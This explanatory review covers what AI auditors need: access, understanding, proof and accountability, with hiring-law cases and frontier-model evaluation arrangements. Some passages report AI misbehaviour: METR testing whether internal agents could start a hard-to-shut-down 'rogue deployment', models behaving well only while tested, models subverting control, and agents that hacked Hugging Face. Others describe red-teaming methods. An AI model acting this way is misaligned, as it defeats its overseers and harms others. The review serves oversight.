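# Information needs of AI auditors: access, understanding, proof and accountability

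## What an AI audit is and what an auditor has to find out

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated claim, rule or standard. The company or public body responsible for the system is called the auditee. Regulators, consultancies, journalists, academics and companies' own staff all carry out audits. Some check whether a system complies with the law, while others test its maker's claims or look for weaknesses before someone exploits them. The systems audited include software that sorts job applications, social media feeds, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

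AI auditing takes its name from financial auditing, but it also descends from studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of a book on AI auditing, traces this history in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026) and gives an early example involving software. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a booking system for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and collected data on this. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president replied, in effect, that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights, and the Board eventually banned such "display bias".

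*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers, along with audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, consultancies and law firms. Only some of these led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule. To get a system changed, an auditor has to obtain the relevant information, understand it, prove what it shows, and present the finding to someone with the power to act.

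### Audits, benchmarks, red-teaming and disclosure

People use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "impact assessment" loosely. Miranda Bogen, speaking in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warned that lawmakers and companies can therefore adopt a box-ticking exercise, believe it is rigorous, and be no safer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer definitions. Evaluation measures or characterises a system, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Assessment is the general word for either. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works through evidence systematically so that other people can rely on the answer.

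A benchmark, in these terms, is a tool for evaluation. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A score of 90% counts as a pass or a fail only once someone has stated what the score ought to be, for which product, and why. Birhane and colleagues applied a similar test when choosing papers for their survey. They counted a study as an audit only if its authors were independent of the team that built the system, named a concrete target, and aimed at least implicitly at accountability. This excluded papers that studied fairness in the abstract.

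In red-teaming, testers attack a system to try to make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a particular failure is possible, but an unsuccessful one is much harder to interpret because the result depends on the testers' skill and time. Auditors can use red-teaming and benchmarks as evidence, but they still need a criterion and a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from risk and impact assessments on the same basis. A risk assessment can end with an open-ended list of concerns, whereas an audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that readers can act on.

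A company's own disclosure, such as the "system card" that an AI developer publishes with a new model, is closer to what an auditor checks than to an audit. Brundage and colleagues write that company staff have the access an audit needs but lack credibility when they vouch for their own product, and that the outsiders who would be believed usually can't get that access.

### Who audits, and what each auditor can see

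Internal auditors work for the auditee and can usually see its training data, code, records and staff. Outside auditors hired by the auditee see what their contract and the auditee allow, typically documents and selected data, and sometimes the system itself. Outside auditors with no tie to the auditee usually see only the released product and whatever the auditee has published, as a customer or member of the public would.

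Auditors with more access tend to be trusted less. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) notes that internal auditors have the data but share the auditee's interests. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that companies rarely share internal results with anyone outside, so outsiders have little reason to believe them. Auditors with no tie to the company can choose what to audit and publish what they like, but Birhane and colleagues point out that they also face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

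According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), some people would deny that a paid consultant provides external oversight, because the auditee pays the bill. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits at the firm BABL AI, consider it acceptable for the auditee to pay for the audit itself if there are strict safeguards, such as a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. Auditees normally pay for financial audits too. In Metaxa's view, the larger difference between financial and AI auditing is that a company under financial audit must hand over its data, while most AI auditors work from the outside without the company's cooperation.

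Papers label auditors inconsistently enough to cause mistakes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call outsiders hired by the auditee "external" and reserve "third-party" for those the auditee has not hired. Birhane and colleagues class hired outsiders as "internal". It is safest to use "third-party auditor" in the broad sense of any auditor from outside the auditee, hired or not.

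### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Most audits aim at accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a narrower meaning than the common one of good behaviour. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In an AI audit, the actor is normally the auditee, and the forum is whoever receives the finding and can act on it, such as a regulator, a court, a board, a legislature, a customer or the public.

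Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, so a company that explains itself to a regulator and receives its approval has still been accountable. Transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having the job of reading it and asking questions.

The auditor is usually not the forum. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste but cannot enforce their recommendations. They depend on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. Most AI auditors also lack enforcement power, and often they have no parliament to act on their findings. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that forums must then work to understand, use and apply.

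### The four needs

What an auditor needs depends on the question. Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, treat audit questions as statements of what information the auditor is after. "Who is the creator of this AI model?" takes one document to answer. Asking which measures developers took against bias, from the first design onwards, could take months of records. Whatever the question, there are four needs:

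1. Access is the ability to obtain accurate information that is relevant to the audit question.
2. Understanding is the ability to say what that information represents, how it came about and how it bears on the question.
3. Proof is evidence strong enough to meet the standard set by whoever must decide.
4. Translation means turning a finding into something a forum can act on, and turning the forum's action into a consequence for the auditee.

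An auditor can meet any of the first three needs and still fail to meet the next. Most of the examples come from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, and to publish the results.

Some would-be auditors cannot tell whether an employer has to publish an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

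Facebook's staff had full access to the formulas behind the News Feed but did not understand the effects of one of them. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, this formula began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The change amplified emotional posts, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

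An auditor can understand a tool well and still be unable to prove a conclusion about it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find under the New York law up to November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex data was missing for some of the applicants the tool had assessed. With data missing, an auditor may know exactly what the tool does and how to compare the groups, but be unable to tell whether the true figure is above or below a threshold.

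Some auditors did produce clear figures, but these had few consequences. US agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. By the auditors' own figures, 53% of the audits contained at least one result below 80%. Such a result does not establish unlawful discrimination, but it would be a natural starting point for a regulator's questions. However, Local Law 144 sets no threshold that a tool must meet, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. New York's State Comptroller later reviewed the responsible city agency and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies. *Auditing Work* (2024), which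 drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

### An invented example: the hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain buys a tool from a software vendor to help it hire shop managers. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV and answers to an online questionnaire, then ranks the applicants. The chain chooses a cut-off score, and its recruiters read only the applications above it. Applicants can state their sex and race on a separate form, but many leave it blank. The vendor says the tool does not disadvantage anyone because of their sex or race, and the chain hires an outside auditor to test that claim.

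| Need | What the auditor of the hiring tool would need |
|---|---|
| Access | Scores and outcomes for past applicants, with sex and race where they gave them; the chain's cut-off; a way to submit made-up applications and see the scores; the vendor's records of how it trained and changed the tool; conversations with recruiters |
| Understanding | Which version of the tool produced the scores; whether the data come from this chain alone or from several of the vendor's clients; what the score is meant to predict; whether recruiters ever look below the cut-off; why some applicants left the form blank |
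| Proof | A comparison of selection rates between groups; enough applicants to make chance an unlikely explanation; a way of handling the blank forms; a threshold that someone fixed before seeing the results |
| Translation | A body with power over the chain or the vendor; a finding in the terms of the rule which that body applies; a remedy that the chain or vendor can carry out, and that someone can check afterwards |

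This is a small job by the standards of the field. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor of a frontier AI developer might ask for, from the model's internal workings to board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

In the example, the information is split between two companies, which is common and makes an audit harder. The vendor knows how the tool works, and the chain knows who applied and where it set the cut-off. An auditor who deals only with the vendor could find the scores even-handed and never learn that the chain's cut-off excludes most applicants from one group.

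### Why the order matters

Each stage depends on what the earlier ones have supplied. If the auditor never obtains the applicants' sex or race, they can't reliably compare the groups, and the city agency will have no finding to enforce. Worse, an early failure can go unnoticed when the later work looks complete. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditors had no real scores and generated them with a random-number function. The published reports gave selection rates and ratios that might have had nothing to do with how the tool treats applicants.

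Success at one stage carries over much less well to the next. In a made-up example, an auditor who has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four stages after reaching it has about a 41% chance of getting through them all (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If access, understanding and proof were certain but translation succeeded one time in ten, the overall chance would be 10%, and improving the first three stages could not raise it. If real audits resemble this second case, wider access on its own would change very little.

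In practice the stages overlap. An auditor puzzled by a column of scores goes back to the vendor with another request, and a court or regulator can sometimes force a company to give access to what it has withheld. Auditors also plan the stages in the reverse of the order in which they carry them out. Cen and Alur, who recommend treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, point out that the auditor can work out what evidence is needed only after someone has set the terms of the test, including what to presume and how much risk of a wrong verdict to tolerate. For the hiring tool, the auditor would therefore ask the city agency what it would accept as a violation before asking the vendor for any data.

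## Access: what auditors are shown and on whose terms

Once the auditor of the retail chain's hiring tool knows what the city agency would accept as a violation, they can ask the vendor for evidence. The kind of audit they can do depends heavily on the access the vendor offers. It might be a web page for submitting made-up applications, or a desk in the vendor's office with a copy of the tool and the records of how its engineers trained it.

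### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three kinds of access from software testing and adds a fourth.

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The auditor of the hiring tool could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. An auditor of a chatbot can run a set of test questions, or use software that keeps rewording a request until the model misbehaves. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A company that knows the test cases in advance can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

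Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system, commonly the probability a language model gave to each possible next word. A refusal looks the same from outside whether the model was 51% or 99.9% likely to refuse. With the probabilities, an auditor can tell when rewording a request has made the model more likely to comply, even if it still refuses.

White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while handling an input. It also includes gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would alter the result. An auditor can use gradients to work out, with much less guesswork, how to change an input to make a failure more likely. Activations can help an auditor find out what information the model is using, such as whether a hiring tool has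 inferred applicants' sex from their hobbies. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether it has a dangerous ability it doesn't normally display.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and uses a system, such as documents, code, training data and internal test results. White-box access doesn't replace it. An auditor with the hiring tool's weights might discover that the tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks, but would need the training records to learn that the vendor had trained it on the careers of managers promoted in the 1990s.

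These categories are broad, and companies can offer parts of them separately. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* lists functions that a developer could provide or withhold individually, such as fine-tuning a model, inspecting its gradients and changing its activations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggests giving outside evaluators access to a model's training in steps. They would first test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, then inspect the training data, and eventually review the decisions developers made in response to what they saw during training.

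### Conditions that change what access is worth

Two auditors with the same kind of access can be in very different positions, depending on the terms.

One important condition of access is which version of the system auditors see. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center test early versions. The team later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version, which was better at solving problems. A year later, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that Google DeepMind gave outside testers a model that already had safety training and did not let them fine-tune it. Such testers may learn how the safeguards perform, but they can't tell what the model could do if someone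 removed those safeguards.

Testing only the finished version is not enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use models internally long before releasing them, and that a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In addition, some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, and that evaluators need white-box access to detect or counteract this.

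The number of queries matters because serious failures can be rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor allowed 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance.

Auditors may also need to question staff and spend time on site. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique by an Anthropic team tasked with finding holes in the company's safety case. Reviewers can't request a document like this unless they know it exists, which is one reason to talk to staff. For its review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) got answers to more than two dozen questions.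 Some jobs also require working on site. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Auditors also need to be free to choose their questions and publish the answers. A company that picks the topic can steer an auditor towards its strengths without hiding any documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, so auditors should at least be able to publish the conditions of their access.

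### Access, transparency and usable access

Access is what a particular auditor can see, whereas transparency is what everyone can see. A company can provide a lot of one and little of the other.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on evidence that another expert might have read differently.

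Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had far less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review but removed nothing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that giving a few evaluators access is a poor substitute for public evidence, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. In financial auditing, by contrast, investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the underlying invoices because accountants share detailed rules for judging them. Where such rules don't exist, outside experts need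 the evidence to develop them.

Auditors also need access they can use. A million chat logs are of little help if the auditor can only read them one at a time on a company's screen. Data can also be incomplete in ways the recipient can't see. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics studying political content left out about half of its US users. Some of the researchers had already spent months or years working with it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that leading developers have promised them access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, gives part of an answer in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), where she says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

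### Reasons for refusing access

Companies usually refuse access on grounds of trade secrets, personal data, security or cost. Auditors in other fields have dealt with all four.

Trade secrets are probably the most common reason for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't publish. But accountants routinely see margins, contracts and unannounced deals. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor a right to see its books at all times and to demand explanations from its staff, and the auditor owes the company confidentiality in return. AI developers have the extra worry that a valuable training method may be simple enough for an auditor to memorise. This concern is reasonable, since METR has worked with several competing developers. Large accounting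 firms also audit competitors, and they manage the conflict by keeping their teams apart. Confidentiality therefore answers most of the case against showing secrets to an auditor, though it doesn't give a company a reason to publish them.

Personal data raises a different problem because the confidential information belongs to someone else. Medical research has long addressed this by having people who join a clinical trial sign a consent form, which explains that auditors and inspectors may read their original medical records in confidence. The retail chain could put a similar notice on its application form and remove names from the records before the auditor sees them. Neither step would help with the forms that applicants left blank, because the company never had that data.

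Security is a stronger objection, especially for frontier models, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. Auditors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR's earlier statement, *How we protect confidential information* (2026), describes advice from outside specialists, security tests at least once a year, and automatic escalation of alerts that staff have not resolved within 12 hours.

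These incidents are a good reason to control how auditors work. Developers have most reason to fear that someone will copy the weights, and Casper and colleagues describe a way to prevent auditors from doing so. Under "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. By their account, this permits every evaluation technique that full white-box access does.

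IT auditors have used a physical version of this arrangement. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury, England, inspected the source code of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, under a board led by British security officials. The code stayed under control, and the inspectors still published serious criticisms. But for years they could not confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in British phone networks, and any AI auditor might face the same problem.

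Cost is a fair objection for small companies. A vendor with forty clients might have to answer forty auditors who all want the same records. Cloud software companies largely solved this problem by having one auditor examine their security controls and then sharing the report with customers in confidence. The objection is weaker for the largest AI developers, though the work is still considerable for them. METR thanked staff at each company in its 2026 pilot for their substantial effort.

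Some companies also say that auditors don't need deeper access. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim to the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, and experiments comparing different kinds of access now provide direct evidence on it.

### Taking access from outside

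Auditors who expect a refusal can collect evidence without asking. Some scrape a website, which means using software to copy large numbers of its pages. Others set up test accounts. For an investigation published in 2021, the Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, assigned them interests, and recorded how the feed changed depending on which videos the accounts lingered on. A third method is data donation, in which volunteers share what a platform has shown them.

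None of these methods lets the company choose the evidence, but the company can often shut them down. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that they had collected data without authorisation. The legal risk has eased somewhat in the United States, though a company can still close accounts or sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fake profiles, and a federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the main federal hacking law.

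Outside methods also show only what reaches users. Test accounts may not behave like people, and volunteers may differ from other users. An auditor of the hiring tool could submit fictitious applications and count the interview invitations, but would not see the scores or the cut-off and could not tell whether the tool or the recruiters had caused a difference in invitations.

### Access by agreement: METR's 2026 pilot

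Most outside assessors of frontier models get access by agreement with the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the most ambitious such assessment up to that point. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

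Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. This included the raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents of misbehaviour and described their monitoring systems. They also stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Checking that statement would require examining the training itself, which is deeper access than running the finished model.

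METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

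The companies still kept considerable power. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could withdraw without an announcement until it had approved information for the report. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company took part and withdrew.

The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR promises that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This promise depends on METR's own judgement of what was important, which it acknowledges was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention these individually because its conclusions did not depend on them. The statement also cannot cover information that a company never showed METR.

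METR openly says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

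### Embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR such access, saying it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the evaluators' conclusions.

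OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including Apollo Research and Transluce, a research group that builds tools for understanding AI behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a broader project on whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

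The terms differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | People and time | What the assessor could examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Four-week assessment window | Most capable internal models; non-public information about their abilities, use and monitoring | Companies could redact their own non-public information but could not block the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR | Three authors; a "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
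| METR's team at Anthropic | Six people on site, from October 2026 | Employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Internal tests of alignment after the later stages of training | Transluce will share its findings with the company and the public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo will publish reports and can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

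A right to describe redactions, such as METR now has at Anthropic, is important because it lets an auditor tell readers about evidence they can't see. Under an approach that METR published in October 2026, it can disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers know from this disclosure that most of the best evidence behind METR's November assessment is secret. METR was also able to publish an uncomfortable conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

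Investigators need more than a company's report to find out why a model misbehaved. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR set out what it would need, which The Decoder lists in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They need complete transcripts of what the agents did, or the environments in which they did it, and they need to interview staff. They should be able to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address its cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

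Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more basic objection. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. The right to publish answers part of the criticism, since ending the arrangement after a bad report would do some damage to a company's reputation. The company could still end it, though, whereas a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

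### Access by legal right

The EU has gone furthest in giving outsiders a right to information that companies would rather keep private. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives three groups access to these companies' data.

Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a platform is obeying the law, and can require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. "Vetted researchers" can get non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and what platforms do to reduce them. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A wider group,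 including researchers at non-profits, can get data already visible on the platform.

To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. An objection has to include another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides how to proceed. A trade secret can therefore change how the platform provides access, but the platform can't simply refuse because of it.

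The largest platforms had to obey the Act from August 2023, but vetted researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Early enforcement concerned public data, which should have been easier to provide. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it so burdensome for researchers to request public data that they often ended up with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

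Article 37 gives professional auditors a separate right of access. The same large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditor all relevant data, access to their premises and answers to questions. This is close to a financial auditor's position, although the platform chooses and pays the audit firm.

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives most of its access rights to public authorities. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside group such as METR has no such right unless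 the Commission appoints it.

Hiring tools fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems. National authorities can see a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other methods insufficient. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Vendors of hiring tools can normally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. If the retail chain operated in the EU and hired one anyway, the Act would give that auditor no right of access, so the auditor could see only what the chain's contract with the vendor allowed.

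## How much access is enough

An auditor who has to negotiate for access, like the one examining the retail chain's hiring tool, needs to know what access to insist on, because the audit may be worthless with too little and the vendor may walk away if asked for everything. For years researchers could only argue about how much was enough. More recently they have run experiments in which auditors, or programs standing in for them, get different amounts of access to systems whose faults the experimenters already know.

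### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues make the best-known case for deeper access. Their argument has six premises:

1. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't show that none does.
2. The auditor's choice of inputs shapes the result. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.
3. Outputs alone don't reveal which component produced them. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request might contain a safe model, or an unsafe model behind a filter.
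4. Outputs are weak evidence of why a system did something. Methods that vary the input and watch the output often misidentify the cause, and language models' explanations of their own answers tend not to match how they reached them.
5. White-box and outside-the-box access allow methods that reduce these problems.
6. Developers can give that access without much added risk of leaks.

Some researchers conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead regulators and the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

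The premise that a finite number of queries cannot rule out dangerous behavior is hard to dispute. However many safe answers a chatbot gives, some unusual phrasing could still reliably trigger a dangerous one.

The claim that inside access brings better methods is more open to question. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, and report that they found no difference in the examples they tried. With white-box access, they can also train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the activations may not contain the information the model would need to pander, which is evidence about conversations the auditor never tried. But the classifier might also fail because it is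 a poor one.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are immature. When they wrote, nobody had thoroughly analyzed the computations inside a large model. They also grant that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten prompts, are competitive with gradient-based attacks. Their argument therefore shows that white-box auditors have more methods, but experiments are needed to determine how often those methods find something that black-box testing would miss.

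### The argument for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur instead ask which parts of a system give conclusive evidence about its behaviour. Two vendors could use the same training data, the same training procedure or the same model design and still produce hiring tools that treat applicants quite differently. Only the finished model gives conclusive evidence of how it behaves, so auditors must at least be able to query it.

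They see several practical advantages in stopping at black-box access unless the audit question demands more. It exposes few trade secrets and little personal data. Auditors can test situations that haven't arisen yet, and can keep using the same test after the developer rebuilds the system. Regulators could also apply one standard test to many companies, which would be impossible if every audit depended on the details of each company's software.

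Whether an auditor should get more access depends on what they have to establish. New York's hiring law requires auditors to establish selection rates, which they can estimate by running a suitable sample of applicants through the tool. Cen and Alur doubt that this takes more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant population. They accept that queries can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Intent matters in much of US law, and an auditor assessing it would also need access to documents and staff.

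### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers accept that black-box access is too little for some audits, and both value records of how a company built its system. They differ partly over who should have to justify themselves. Under Cen and Alur's approach, an auditor who wants the weights has to explain why the audit question requires them. Casper and colleagues think anyone who wants a high level of scrutiny should provide a high level of access, because auditors often can't know in advance what they are looking for.

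They also have different audits in mind. Cen and Alur's main example is a comparison of averages, which an auditor can estimate from a sample. Casper and colleagues are more worried about rare failures and hidden abilities, which may not show up in a sample.

Cen and Alur directly disagree with Casper and colleagues on one factual point, whether a developer can make black-box results misleading. Cen and Alur point out that human recruiters can mislead an auditor by pretending to favour applicants they would normally reject. They write that black-box results for an AI system, by contrast, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues say that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs. Cen and Alur's guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the same system that everyone else uses, though they list manipulation as an open problem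 at the end of their paper.

### An experiment with access, data and compute

Cen has since helped test some of these claims. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how an audit's accuracy changes with three resources. Access means how far into the model the auditor can see. Data means how many queries the auditor can make, or how many of the model's answers they have. Compute, in this study, means the size of the program that does the auditing.

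That program, which the researchers call a probe, is a small neural network that takes the place of a human auditor. It receives what an auditor would see, such as queries, answers and perhaps some of the model's internal values, and outputs a verdict. Because the researchers know the correct verdict in every case, they can train the probe on some cases and score it on others, then repeat this for each combination of access, data and compute.

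Combinations of access and data that score equally well can be plotted as a curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve includes both little access with much data and much access with little data, an auditor can exchange one combination for the other. A vendor that refuses to show the inside of its tool could offer more queries instead.

Each level of access adds to the one before. At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the numbers the answer is based on, which are a raw score for a simple classifier or word probabilities for a language model. Further levels add hidden layers, the intermediate stages of a neural network's calculation, starting with those nearest the output.

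| Task | What the probe must work out | Models audited | Data | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | How far the model's average predictions for two groups differ | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
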